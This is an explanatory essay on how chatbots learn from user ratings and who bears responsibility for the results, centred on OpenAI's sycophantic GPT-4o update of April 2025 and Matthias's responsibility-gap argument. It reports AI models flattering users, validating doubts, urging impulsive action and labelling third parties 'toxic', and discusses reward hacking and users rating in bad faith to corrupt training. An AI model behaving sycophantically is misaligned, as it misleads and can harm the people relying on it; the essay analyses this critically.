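# Feedback loops between people and learning systems, and who is responsible for them

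## How a system learns from the people who use it

Many AI systems learn partly from their users' reactions. A company releases a chatbot, users approve of some answers and complain about others, and the company trains the next version on those reactions. Millions of people then use that version. What they read may change their habits and expectations, and their reactions are used to train the version after it. This cycle is a feedback loop. Video apps have long tuned their recommendations this way, and some chatbots and coding assistants now do the same.

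Feedback loops complicate the old question of who is responsible for a product. The users of a chatbot that flatters people may have helped to make it flattering, whereas drivers do not help to design their cars' brakes. Writers on AI ethics disagree about whether only the companies that build and run such a system have duties, or whether the users, paid raters and others whose feedback shaped it have them too. They also disagree about what the companies owe those people. The answers depend largely on what effect a single piece of feedback has and who decides how much it counts.

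### From one thumbs-up to the next version

When a user clicks the thumbs-up below a chatbot's encouraging reply about her business plan, the company may use the entire conversation for training, not just the rating. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that this may happen even if they have opted out of training in their settings. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has a similar rule for its business products, whose data it otherwise leaves out of training by default. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using the data.

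Next the company turns ratings into a reward signal, the number that tells a system in training how good an output was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rest of the path. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, the training program scores them, and it then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less. User approval is only one possible ingredient of the score. OpenAI also rewards correctness, safety and agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and the relative weight of these signals shapes what comes out. (The company added a thumbs-based signal to its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered people.)

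Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, and its staff try the model by hand. It then runs an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while the rest keep the old one, and compares the two on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User approval can therefore count twice, first as a reward in training and again as evidence for the release, so a fault that users like can get through both stages. If the new version is released, the next person with a business plan will use a model slightly more inclined to encourage her, though nobody could trace that inclination back to the first user's click.

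### Users, annotators and what their reactions mean

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a rating or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the company infers from behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives time spent on a page, closing a tab and repeating a question as examples. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta recorded thumbs and "love" reactions, and whether a user wrote back within ten minutes.

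Users' behaviour provides plenty of feedback, but it is hard to interpret. Someone who keeps writing may be enjoying the conversation or may still be waiting for a usable answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) mined two large collections of real chats for implicit feedback and tested whether its content, such as a request for clarification, could improve a model. The feedback helped on short questions written by people for a benchmark, but not on longer, more complex ones.

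A system that learns from users' reactions can mistake politeness for success. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work for simulated users by day and trained them each night on the attempts that a separate "judge" accepted. One judge, which used only the users' reactions, counted polite resignation as success, and three of its five models collapsed after the first night's training. A later judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and it classified reactions correctly even in a test where customers could not see whether the agent had done the job. Yet 80% of the attempts it accepted for training there were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. The users were simulated, so the percentages may not carry over to real users, but real users' reactions also cannot convey information the users don't have.

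Companies also pay annotators to rate or write outputs. An annotator typically sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, following written instructions. Meta asked its annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, so the resulting reward measured engagement. Such judgements are expensive. According to Lambert, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that users' ratings are free and could allow continuous training.

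Users also rate answers to their own questions, in which they have a stake. So there is an open debate, which Lambert credits to the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. A stranger may be less tempted to reward sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. AI models now do much of the judging that annotators once did, and programs can check answers in fields such as mathematics. But human feedback "continues to play a central role", according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude.

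### Turning judgements into rewards

When people choose between two answers, the usual way to get a reward from their choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score, here *a* for answer A and *b* for answer B, and sets the chance that a judge prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both would change nothing. If 60% of judges prefer A, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In practice, a company builds a reward model by altering a language model to output a single score, then adjusting it to make the choices in its data as probable as possible. The reward model can score answers that no person has read, so a limited number of human choices can guide training on any number of new outputs.

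Human choices are noisy. When three annotators judged each pair at Meta, a reward model's accuracy at predicting the label of one annotator picked at random stayed near 59 or 60% during training. On pairs where all three agreed, its accuracy rose from about 67% to 71%.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single replies need different treatment because they do not compare two answers. One user rates an answer about tax and another rates a poem. For this kind of data, Meta trained classifiers to estimate the probability that a reply will get a given reaction, such as a thumbs-up. The estimate can also reflect how easy the question is to answer well, how generous the user is, and whether the user clicks only when annoyed. A paired comparison cancels out these influences because the same person judges two answers to the same question. Williams and colleagues used another method, Kahneman-Tversky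 Optimization, which its inventors designed for outputs individually labeled good or bad.

Companies differ on how far to trust users' signals. Nie and colleagues found them noisy even after heavy filtering, and made annotators' choices the main reward. Meta used only two user signals, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation, to help select examples for training. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, favours training on user behaviour. It argues that a learned reward model invites reward hacking, meaning high scores earned in ways the designers did not want, while real behaviour reflects real preferences. In its A/B test, training on user behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. But watch time is very similar to the behaviour the system trained on, so the result does not show whether viewers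 were better off.

### A worked example of the loop

Once answers have rewards, training has to change the model. The standard formula is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to", so that one divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this formula as the exact solution to a trade-off. The company wants a high average reward, but subtracts a penalty, multiplied by β, for moving away from the old model. A small β makes moving cheap. Real training only approximates the formula, which is still the simplest way to see what a loop does.

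A hypothetical chatbot answers in two styles, agreeable and candid, each half the time. Users approve of most answers in both styles, 70% of the agreeable ones and 60% of the candid ones. The company uses approval as the reward and sets β at 0.05. One round of training then multiplies the ratio of agreeable to candid answers by exp((0.70 − 0.60)/0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.4, so agreeable answers make up 7.4/8.4, or about 88%, of the total. A ten-point gap in approval has produced a 76-point gap in how often the model uses each style.

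Now suppose that users grow used to agreement and the approval gap widens to 0.12. The second round multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(0.12/0.05), or about 11, and agreeable answers reach about 99%. Most of this increase would have happened without the change in users. Had the gap stayed at 0.10, the second round would still have produced 98%, because it starts from a model that already leans toward agreement. The wider gap has a larger proportional effect on candid answers, which make up 1.2% of the total instead of 1.8%.

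The outcome depends heavily on choices that no user makes. With β at 0.5, the same approval rates would yield 55% agreeable answers after the first round. With β back at 0.05, the agreeable share would fall to 27% if the company added an accuracy reward of 0.15 for candid answers. The choice of "old" model also matters. Anchoring the second round to the original chatbot would hold the agreeable share at 92% even with the wider gap. Meta's anchor was a running average of the initial model and later versions.

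The assumption that users approve more of the agreeable style has some indirect support. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the general condition, where β is the inverse of the one used here. Agreement with users' false beliefs increases exactly when, among the old model's answers, agreement goes together with a high value of the exponential term. In the paper's experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and behaviour drifted in every setting tested. The result also depends on how often the old model gave agreeable answers. If the invented chatbot had started with 1% agreeable answers, the first round would have raised that only to 7%.

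A reward model is an estimate, and it becomes unreliable when training optimizes too hard for its scores. Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version of the company's model above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. When real users tried the new version, the depth of their engagement was 2.9% lower. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### Three speeds

The fastest feedback loop happens within a conversation and does not change the model's weights. If a user writes "shorter, please", the next answer is shorter because the model takes the whole conversation as its input. Memory extends this loop over weeks, as the service stores notes about a user and supplies them to the model in later chats. The effects stay with that one user. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and training, so switching off one does not switch off the other.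 It also reports that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Periodic retraining changes the system for everyone over weeks or months. Meta went through 15 model versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Of the eight it released after the public launch, seven raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. Feedback on an old model is less informative about the current one, so providers have a reason to retrain often. When Meta trained the same model on prompts from conversations with its latest version, depth of engagement was 10.6% higher than when it used prompts from earlier versions. Reward models also become outdated, and on comparisons Meta collected from live chats after training them, they picked the preferred reply only 50 to 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the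 shifting nature of live conversation. It is unclear from their figures how much of the shift comes from changes in the model's replies and how much from changes in what people want, a two-way process that some researchers call human-AI coevolution.

At the third speed, the loop runs almost continuously. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company behind the coding tool Cursor can release a new version of its model as often as every five hours. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposed this kind of loop for general assistants as the next step after experiments on a fixed set of user conversations.

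### The parties, and three senses of "responsible"

Six kinds of party have a place in or around such a loop.

- The provider develops the system, chooses the reward signals and the strength of the update, and decides what to release.
- The deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's system in its own work or service, as an insurer might on its website. It can sometimes close the loop off. Anthropic lets the owner of a business account disable the thumbs buttons for all its members.
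- The annotator rates or writes outputs for pay, under instructions that usually come from the provider.
- The user gives feedback in passing, often without meaning to.
- An organised group of users coordinates its feedback, perhaps to get a fault corrected. Williams and colleagues also warn of users who rate strategically to encourage harmful behaviour.
- The affected non-user never touches the system. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude pronounced people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship. The person under discussion had no button to press.

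The word "contributor" covers anyone whose feedback or data helps to shape a system, whether paid, unpaid or unaware of it.

Calling one of these parties responsible can mean several things. Causal responsibility is the factual matter of whether the party's actions partly caused the harm. Moral responsibility concerns blame for what has happened and duties to prevent or repair harm. Legal responsibility is whatever a statute, contract or court assigns, and it can arise without blame, as when the law makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of negligence. The user who clicked on the encouraging reply is a very small cause of the next version's flattery, but this alone doesn't make her morally or legally responsible for it.

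Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition is that the person could have acted otherwise in a way that affected the outcome. The knowledge condition is that she knew what she was doing and what would probably come of it, or was at fault for not knowing. The user controls her click, but not β, the other rewards or the release. She knows that the reply pleased her, but she may not know whether her plan is sound or that her rating is used in training.

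The provider controls nearly all of the pipeline and can study ratings in bulk. It can learn, for instance, that people reward validation, rate before the consequences arrive, and cannot see everything a chatbot does, three of the reasons Williams and colleagues give for misleading feedback. It may still fail to foresee a particular behaviour, since a chatbot can learn to agree with users without an engineer programming it to. When no person had both the control and the knowledge needed to be blamed for a harm, there is a responsibility gap. Duties to prevent or repair harm are easier to assign, because a party can have them without being to blame.

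### Why a learning loop is not oversight

A "human in the loop" normally means a person who checks a machine's decisions and can stop a bad one. Giving a system feedback that it learns from is a different role, even when many people do it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that companies and officials often use the phrase as reassurance where nobody has shown that the human has any effect. Even a person who does check decisions may add little. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones.

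Wilson and colleagues accept that learning from feedback is a real loop, but add that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". An overseer reviews a particular decision, ideally before it takes effect, and has the authority to change it. A user who clicks thumbs-down has already received the answer, and her click can at most change how likely other people are to get similar answers later. An annotator may be judging a conversation that ended weeks earlier, and neither the annotator nor the user can halt a release.

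They understate the problem when they write that decision systems which learn interactively are nowhere near use in consequential settings. That may be true of formal decisions such as medical triage, but chatbots that learn from users' reactions are already widely used, and OpenAI acknowledges that people have come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In those conversations, the only person checking an answer is often the user, who asked because she did not know it.

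## The case for holding the companies responsible

Users' clicks on feedback buttons helped make ChatGPT flatter them after an update in April 2025. But OpenAI decided whether to train on those clicks, how much weight to give them and whether to release the result. The case for holding companies responsible starts from that control. It also rests on companies' ability to find patterns in feedback that no user can see, and on the money they make from the finished product. Each of these supports a separate argument, and the arguments do not apply equally to providers and deployers. The April update is a good test of these arguments because OpenAI published a long account of its own mistakes and reporters later questioned its staff.

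### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, each with a slightly different training recipe. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI ran A/B tests on some of its users with the handful of candidates that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

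The update included the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Employees told the Times that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. None of the tests that the company required for a release measured sycophancy, although its published rules prohibited it. Those rules, as quoted in Fortune, state that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

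One check did pick up the problem, when members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had opened a channel on the company's internal chat service to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before the release. In either case, the company knew that its experts were uneasy, but it released the update because its metrics were good.

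OpenAI released HH to everyone on April 24 and 25, and complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI found that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

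That version, from late March, was called GG, and it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had been too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not revert to an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore kept using a model that was still sycophantic, though less so.

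The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so few of these cases can be evidence about the thumbs signal. They are better evidence that OpenAI was slow to look for such harm.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It went further in a longer account on May 2, writing that user feedback was critical to its decisions but that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.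 It also planned to offer volunteers an early "alpha" version of some models, announce even subtle updates, and publish their known limitations.

OpenAI kept the promise about testing. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports sycophancy scores on conversations resembling real traffic, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the model that replaced it for everyday use scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying ones. These are the company's own measurements. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if its tests score answers the same way, some of the improvement could be reward hacking. Even so, OpenAI changed the training itself, which the experts consulted by Fortune (2025) had thought necessary.

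In May OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. By October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, it had created a test set for emotional reliance and worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Users also got the choice of personalities that OpenAI's first statement had promised.

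It is less clear what became of the alpha phase and the fuller release notes. The promise to block launches is the most important and the hardest to check, since outsiders rarely hear about a model that a company decided not to release. Better tests do not replace that promise. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run the right tests and so did not know that its model was disobeying its goals. That is true of the formal tests, but OpenAI's own experts had warned it, and it had no rule that such a warning could stop a release.

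### The argument from control

Anyone who can offer a harmless version of a product instead of a harmful one, at reasonable cost, has a duty to do so. In a feedback loop, the provider makes most of the choices that matter, including whether to withhold a model that users like.

The weights a company gives to different rewards can determine whether training favours candid or flattering answers. Suppose that its primary reward scores candid answers 0.10 higher than flattering ones, while user approval scores them 0.15 lower. If the primary reward makes up 90% of the total, candid answers lead by 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.075. With equal weights, flattering answers lead by 0.025. Training starts to favour flattery once user approval makes up more than 40% of the total, even if users' preferences stay the same. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but it has described this kind of shift.

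OpenAI can be held responsible for the flattery even if it didn't intend it. The company could have given less weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or held HH back while it investigated, and either step would probably have spared users most of what followed.

The argument also applies to deployers, who are responsible for their own choices. OpenAI lets developers attach their own message to every prompt their customers send, and it trains its models to follow that message over the customer's. A shop that instructs its chatbot to keep people talking is responsible for the instruction, even if it had no part in training the model. The provider still has more power, because its system message outranks the developer's and it sets the terms of use, so it also has some responsibility for what it lets deployers do. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and sexual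 exchanges between users and their chatbots were common. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content.

### The argument from information

A user who gets a gushing reply cannot tell whether it is a fluke or whether a million other people are getting the same treatment, but the provider can find out. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. A doctor with one such patient, or the patient's family, could not have known that the problem was so widespread.

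In the spring of 2025 OpenAI did not know it either, because its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress. So the argument has to rest on what a company could find out with reasonable effort. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by not looking, which would give it a reason to collect clicks and ignore conversations.

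OpenAI also had reasons to look for harm. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a stream of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had tested OpenAI's technology in the Replika period and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

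A deployer usually knows less than the provider about the model and more about its own customers. Replika's head of AI at the time knew that many users had fallen in love with their chatbots. Such knowledge supports a duty to monitor the service and warn the provider, but not a duty to correct a reward signal the deployer has never seen.

### The argument from profit

It seems fair that those who gain from a risky activity should pay for the harm it causes, even when they could not have prevented a particular accident. This argument supports compensation better than it supports blame. It also suggests a reason to distrust how a company interprets its own data, because the behaviour that harms some users may be bringing in revenue.

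By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. The company defends the measure by arguing that people come back to useful products. But a study that OpenAI began with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024 found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A rising return rate is therefore poor evidence that users are doing well. The finding does not prove that ChatGPT harmed the heaviest users, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

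OpenAI still had an incentive to increase engagement after the scandal. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that he wanted to pause side projects for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. One of his intended methods was "better use of user signals", as quoted in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism interpreted this as a return to chasing engagement. The same signals can also help a company find faults, but outsiders cannot see how OpenAI uses them.

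The argument from profit clearly applies to commercial deployers. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they depended on their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. The argument doesn't apply to a charity that runs a free advice chatbot, though the charity is still responsible for its instructions to the model. Taken alone, the argument also covers too many people. Shareholders and chip suppliers profit from ChatGPT, but nobody expects them to test it for flattery. Profit adds to the duties of a company that already has some control over the system, but it is a weak basis for assigning duties to those who have none.

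### Whether blaming users lets companies off

A different kind of argument concerns the effects of talking about users' duties at all. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, the AI ethics researchers Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object to what they call the moralisation of individual AI use. People scold each other for cheating with chatbots or wasting electricity by thanking them, while companies attach disclaimers to products that they could redesign. ChatGPT's notice that it "can make mistakes" leaves the checking to the user, although the system is built to sound confident. Replika warns its users that AI is not equipped to give advice. Maitra and colleagues ask why teenagers can freely use an app that is misleading enough to need such a warning.

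Maitra and colleagues argue that blaming users is often unfair, because the products work against the restraint that people ask of users. A chatbot that ends each answer by suggesting another question, for example, makes it harder for users to save energy. They also argue that blaming users is counterproductive. Public debate has limited room, and they take studies of climate politics to suggest that stories about personal virtue push out stories about systemic causes. They borrow a historical example from the philosopher Matej Cíbik, who argues that campaigns to abolish slavery achieved more than campaigns to free slaves because they directed attention to the law and away from individual owners. Maitra and colleagues therefore want structural remedies, such as compensation, product recalls, better design and new legislation, which put duties on governments as well as companies.

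They say that they do not want to "imply that users bear no responsibility at all" and that courts have rightly punished lawyers for citing false information from AI systems. But they argue that individual misuse does not justify weaker safety measures.

None of their examples involves people whose feedback trains a system, but the argument extends easily to them. A campaign asking users to rate responses more thoughtfully would cost OpenAI nothing and would not change how much weight the thumbs signal carries. Still, the second claim is about the consequences of a public debate, so it can show that stressing users' duties is unwise, but users might have those duties anyway. The April episode also complicates the idea that attention is in fixed supply. Individual users complained loudly, and within days their complaints had forced the company to act. Users who complain about a provider do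 not seem to draw attention away from its accountability in the way that users who police each other might.

### The users who preferred the flattering model

The obvious objection is that OpenAI gave people what they wanted. Testers preferred HH, and many users remained loyal to GPT-4o long after the rollback. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off access to the old model. This provoked the largest user backlash in the company's history, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o. When OpenAI moved to retire it again in early 2026, Fortune (2026) described users begging Altman to keep it. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made that user feel it.

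The reply is that people can prefer an answer without choosing how a model is trained. Pupils may prefer a teacher who gives everyone top marks, but the school decides whether to promote teachers based on their pupils' approval. HH's testers showed which answers they liked, but nobody asked them whether OpenAI should train on those likes, and they could hardly have judged how much weight the likes should get. They were also a small group who tried the model briefly, and when everyone else received it, the most vocal users hated it.

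Later events support the reply. OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic by rewarding different answers, without first persuading its users to want less flattery. Some users found the new model cold, and Fortune reports that OpenAI took the taste for GPT-4o's warmth into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users' wishes mattered in both cases, but the company decided how to respond to them.

That the companies make these decisions doesn't settle what they should decide. The #keep4o campaign rejects the description of GPT-4o as "excessively flattering" and presents the model as a tool people rely on for their work and stability. A company that overrides the settled wishes of informed adults needs a good reason. Separate settings for tone ease the conflict, because a person can then choose a friendlier chatbot without making everyone else's more flattering. She also bears more responsibility for that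 choice than for a click whose effects she could not know.

Competition also limits the reply. If users leave a candid chatbot for a flattering rival, a provider that keeps its training rule will lose customers. OpenAI's internal messages suggest it felt this pressure strongly. This pressure may reduce the blame on any single company, and it is a reason for rules that bind all of them.

### Feedback given in bad faith

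Some users rate strategically to encourage harmful behaviour. They are a hard case for the claim that users are not responsible, since they do not choose the training rule.

The hypothetical chatbot gives agreeable and candid answers equally often. Suppose now that ordinary users approve of 60% of each, and that an organised group supplies 5% of the ratings on each style, approving every agreeable answer and rejecting every candid one. Approval of agreeable answers rises to 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 = 62%, and approval of candid ones falls to 57%. One round of training then raises the agreeable share from 50% to about 73% if β is 0.05, but only to about 52% if β is 0.5.

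The members of the group did not set β, but it would be odd to excuse them for that reason, since they foresaw the result and worked together to bring it about. The reply about training rules is therefore weaker than it first seemed. Ordinary users escape most of the blame because they meant no harm and could not see what their clicks would do, but the group has neither excuse.

When a group of users plans to abuse a rating system, their responsibility does not reduce the company's. A company that trains on public ratings can expect some abuse, and it can limit the influence of any one account or look for suspicious patterns before training. The argument that the company is responsible because it knows more is weaker here than usual, since the group knows about its plan and the company may not. But only the company can compare ratings across thousands of accounts and throw them out.

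## The case that learning leaves no one fully responsible

It is fair to blame a company for what its system learned from users only if the company could have foreseen it, at least roughly. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that often neither the makers nor the operators of learning machines can foresee what the machines will do, so nobody is responsible for some of the harms that result. The paper has shaped the debate on AI and responsibility ever since, although the Galway lecturer John Danaher called it "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (Irish Times, 2023).

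### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility for using it on those terms. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is at fault and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive.

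Learning, he argues, makes cases without a responsible person much more common. His argument has four steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice.
2. A machine that keeps learning after delivery changes the rules it acts on, so its maker can no longer predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
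3. Its operator often cannot supervise it either, because the machine has information that the operator lacks or works too fast.
4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts have changed their own settings since installation. It may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually become as short as possible, but that doesn't rule out a half-hour wait in the meantime. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designer must permit them. If it uses a neural network, the designer cannot read what it has learned and has to test the network instead, and the test results go out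 of date as the network changes.

Matthias writes that as the programmer's influence over a machine shrinks, the influence of its operating environment grows, and that this environment may include a great many users. Together, the users gain some of the control that the programmer gives up, but no single user gains enough to be responsible for the result. Matthias does not consider whether people who shape a machine by using it might have duties of their own.

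Matthias thought that society had to choose between giving up such machines and facing a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. He considered giving them up unrealistic because tasks such as medical diagnosis and traffic control had become too complex for simpler machines. But he did not conclude that victims should go without a remedy, and he called for changes in moral practice and legislation. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. In 2023 he told the Irish Times that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, which is closer to the case for holding companies responsible than to his original argument.

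### Where the argument is weakest

A lift manufacturer that cannot predict every journey can still add a rule that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes. Designers often control the limits of a system's behaviour without controlling what it does within them. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as "a different point". That responsibility may be what matters most to a victim. For example, a company that could not have predicted a particular reply from its chatbot still decided to release the chatbot.

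Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge because it cannot rule out errors. Yet people blame a drunk driver who could not have predicted whom he would hit. For blame, it is usually enough that he knew the kind of harm he was risking and could have avoided the risk.

Matthias's claim that learning machines must give up the separation between training and use has proved only partly true. Most chatbot providers finish training a version before they test and release it. That version can still surprise them, because nobody can test every conversation, but it doesn't keep changing after the tests. His description fits Cursor's coding model, which is retrained almost continuously, much better than it fits GPT-4o.

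The argument is stronger for systems that use language than for lifts. An engineer can write a one-line rule for the longest acceptable wait, but nobody has an equally simple rule for how much flattery is acceptable.

### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts Matthias's readers into those who doubt that the gap exists, those who accept it without much concern, and those who think it is a real problem. Daniel Tigard, who belongs to the first group, opposes both the pessimists who would halt the technology and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He regards holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of technology as it has adapted to other changes.

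When a chatbot misbehaves, people usually seem to find someone to hold responsible. They complain to the company, which apologises and explains. Matthias worried that such blame might be unjust, and the fact that people readily assign it doesn't settle whether it is. Existing practices also don't reach everyone who helped to train a system. People can rebuke a user who boasts online about corrupting a chatbot, but not one whose thumbs-up the company has mixed with millions of others and separated from her name.

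Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges the pessimists to say more clearly when responsibility gaps arise and why anyone should worry about them. One reason to worry is that people want wrongdoers punished and may lose trust in the law if it has nobody to punish. According to Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Königs replies that sanctions can satisfy the public's desire for justice even when their purpose is to prevent future harm. A regulator can fine a company to make it and its rivals more careful, without first proving that anyone deserves to suffer.

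This works well for deterrence but does less for a victim who wants someone to admit having wronged her. It also gives a fairly clear answer about users, since penalising one person for a careless rating would prevent almost nothing, whereas suspending the accounts of an organised group might prevent a good deal. Gogoshin goes further than Königs and doubts that blame is worth protecting at all. She thinks the most important moral issues with AI are how people make moral decisions and "the human actors and agendas" behind the systems, rather than the systems' opacity or the difficulty of controlling them.

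Part of the disagreement may come from treating several problems as one. Philosophers have since distinguished four gaps, of which Matthias described only the first:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to others what happened.
- In a public accountability gap, officials cannot justify to citizens a decision that they made with a machine's help.
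- In an active responsibility gap, people do not know what their duties are, or lack the means or the motive to carry them out.

These problems need different remedies. Better records and tools for studying a model can help a company explain a harm, even if nobody deserves blame for it. Disclosure rules can help citizens question officials. For an ordinary user who rates answers, the most likely gap is in active responsibility, since she may not know that her ratings train anything. The company can close much of that gap by telling her, though she still won't know how much difference her ratings make.

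### Answering for harm without being at fault

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that the makers of autonomous systems can owe a response to harm even when they are not to blame for it. The paper's example is a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. His parents did not do it, but everyone expects them to apologise and help clean up, and would think less of them if they merely scolded the boy as a stranger might.

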